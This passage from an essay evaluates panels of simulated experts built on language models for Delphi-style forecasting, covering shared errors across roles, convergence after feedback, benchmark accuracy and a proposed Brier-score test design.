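On this estimate, 50 roles on one model contain little more information than one answer, and no number of extra roles could raise the figure above 1.33. Using several models helps far more than adding roles. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future* reports research in which forecasts combined from several models were about as accurate as those of human forecasters. But the last two rows of the table overstate the benefit because they assume that different models err independently, when developers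 train them on much of the same text.

In the repeated ransomware study, two models made the same error. The instructions said that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on the GPT-5.1 panel and four of the five on the Claude panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Both panels made this error even though their five experts had different roles, ranging from malware analyst to compliance officer.

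Organisers can make simulated experts look more diverse by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Barrett and colleagues chose a high temperature for this reason. Averaging the answers removes most of the added randomness but does not reduce the error that the simulated experts share. The panel therefore has a wider spread and a lower ρ but contains no more information.

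Feedback makes the problem worse. After one round of it, the difference between roles on the same model shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between models only from 4.8 to 4.4. Each panel had come to agree with itself while the two panels still disagreed with each other. Lorenz and Fritz also report a measure of the spread within each panel:

| Panel | Before feedback | After feedback | Reduction |
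|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

The GPT-5.1 panel converged least, but it had hardly any disagreement at the start. These figures count against the claim in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* that the bandwagon effect is negligible among models because they don't differ in strength of personality. A model doesn't need a personality to move its answer towards a mean in its instructions. Lorenz and Fritz sensibly recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread.

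### What the proponents can claim

Model panels have practical advantages. They avoid the fatigue and dropout that affect human panels, as well as expert fees of several hundred dollars an hour. Organisers can also rerun a study with one piece of evidence removed or new evidence added, without reconvening anyone. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 more recent observations of the ice sheets, its median estimates of their contribution to sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28 percent.

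Companies withdraw and replace their models, which limits how far a study can be repeated. Sarma and colleagues note that newer versions had already replaced the models they used, and that exact replication might not be possible. Repeating a study is still far easier with models than with people, who remember the first one.

The ransom misreading also suggests that organisers could run a questionnaire past several models before sending it to people, which might catch ambiguous terms such as "automated trucks". This modest use doesn't depend on the models' accuracy. In the ransom case, the researchers read the simulated experts' reasons and found that the instructions were ambiguous. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median.

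There is also some evidence that these panels can be accurate. Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks that record how often AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one score at a time and had a panel estimate it from the others. The average errors of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for averaging the remaining scores. Most of this skill disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the AI systems, so it came largely from what the models already knew about those systems. Two of the benchmarks appeared after the models' training data ended, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the scores. The result supports asking a well-informed model, but the panels answered these questions in a single round, so the study did not test whether a Delphi procedure improves the answer.

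On questions without known answers, the researchers could compare the models only with people. In a study that asked how much AI would help someone develop malware, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, and GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. Because the human panels disagreed so much, GPT-5.1's close agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it was right.

### A test that would decide the matter

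A convincing test would use new questions that resolve within a few months, with every forecast recorded beforehand, so that no model could have the answers in its training data or find them online. The organisers would score the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and how well forecasters distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

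| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| One answer from a model, and the average of 50 without roles | The gain from averaging out randomness |
| Fifty answers without roles, and 50 with roles | The value of the roles |
| Second answers with feedback, and second answers without it | The value of the feedback |
| Fifty answers from one model, and ten from each of five models | The value of using different models |
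| The best panel of models, and a mixed human panel with the same briefing | Whether models could replace the people |

If the difference between two panels' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the test would need nearly 800 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.01. With 100 questions, the organisers could reliably detect only an improvement of about 0.03 or more. Human panelists could not answer 800 questions each, but the organisers could divide the questions among several panels. The comparisons between models would be cheap enough to run on all 800.

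A good result on short-range questions would justify using model panels for similar ones, but it would be much weaker evidence for distant ones. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of the ice sheets, both models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. By 2300 the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6, and no forecast that resolves within six months can show which model is more accurate at that range.
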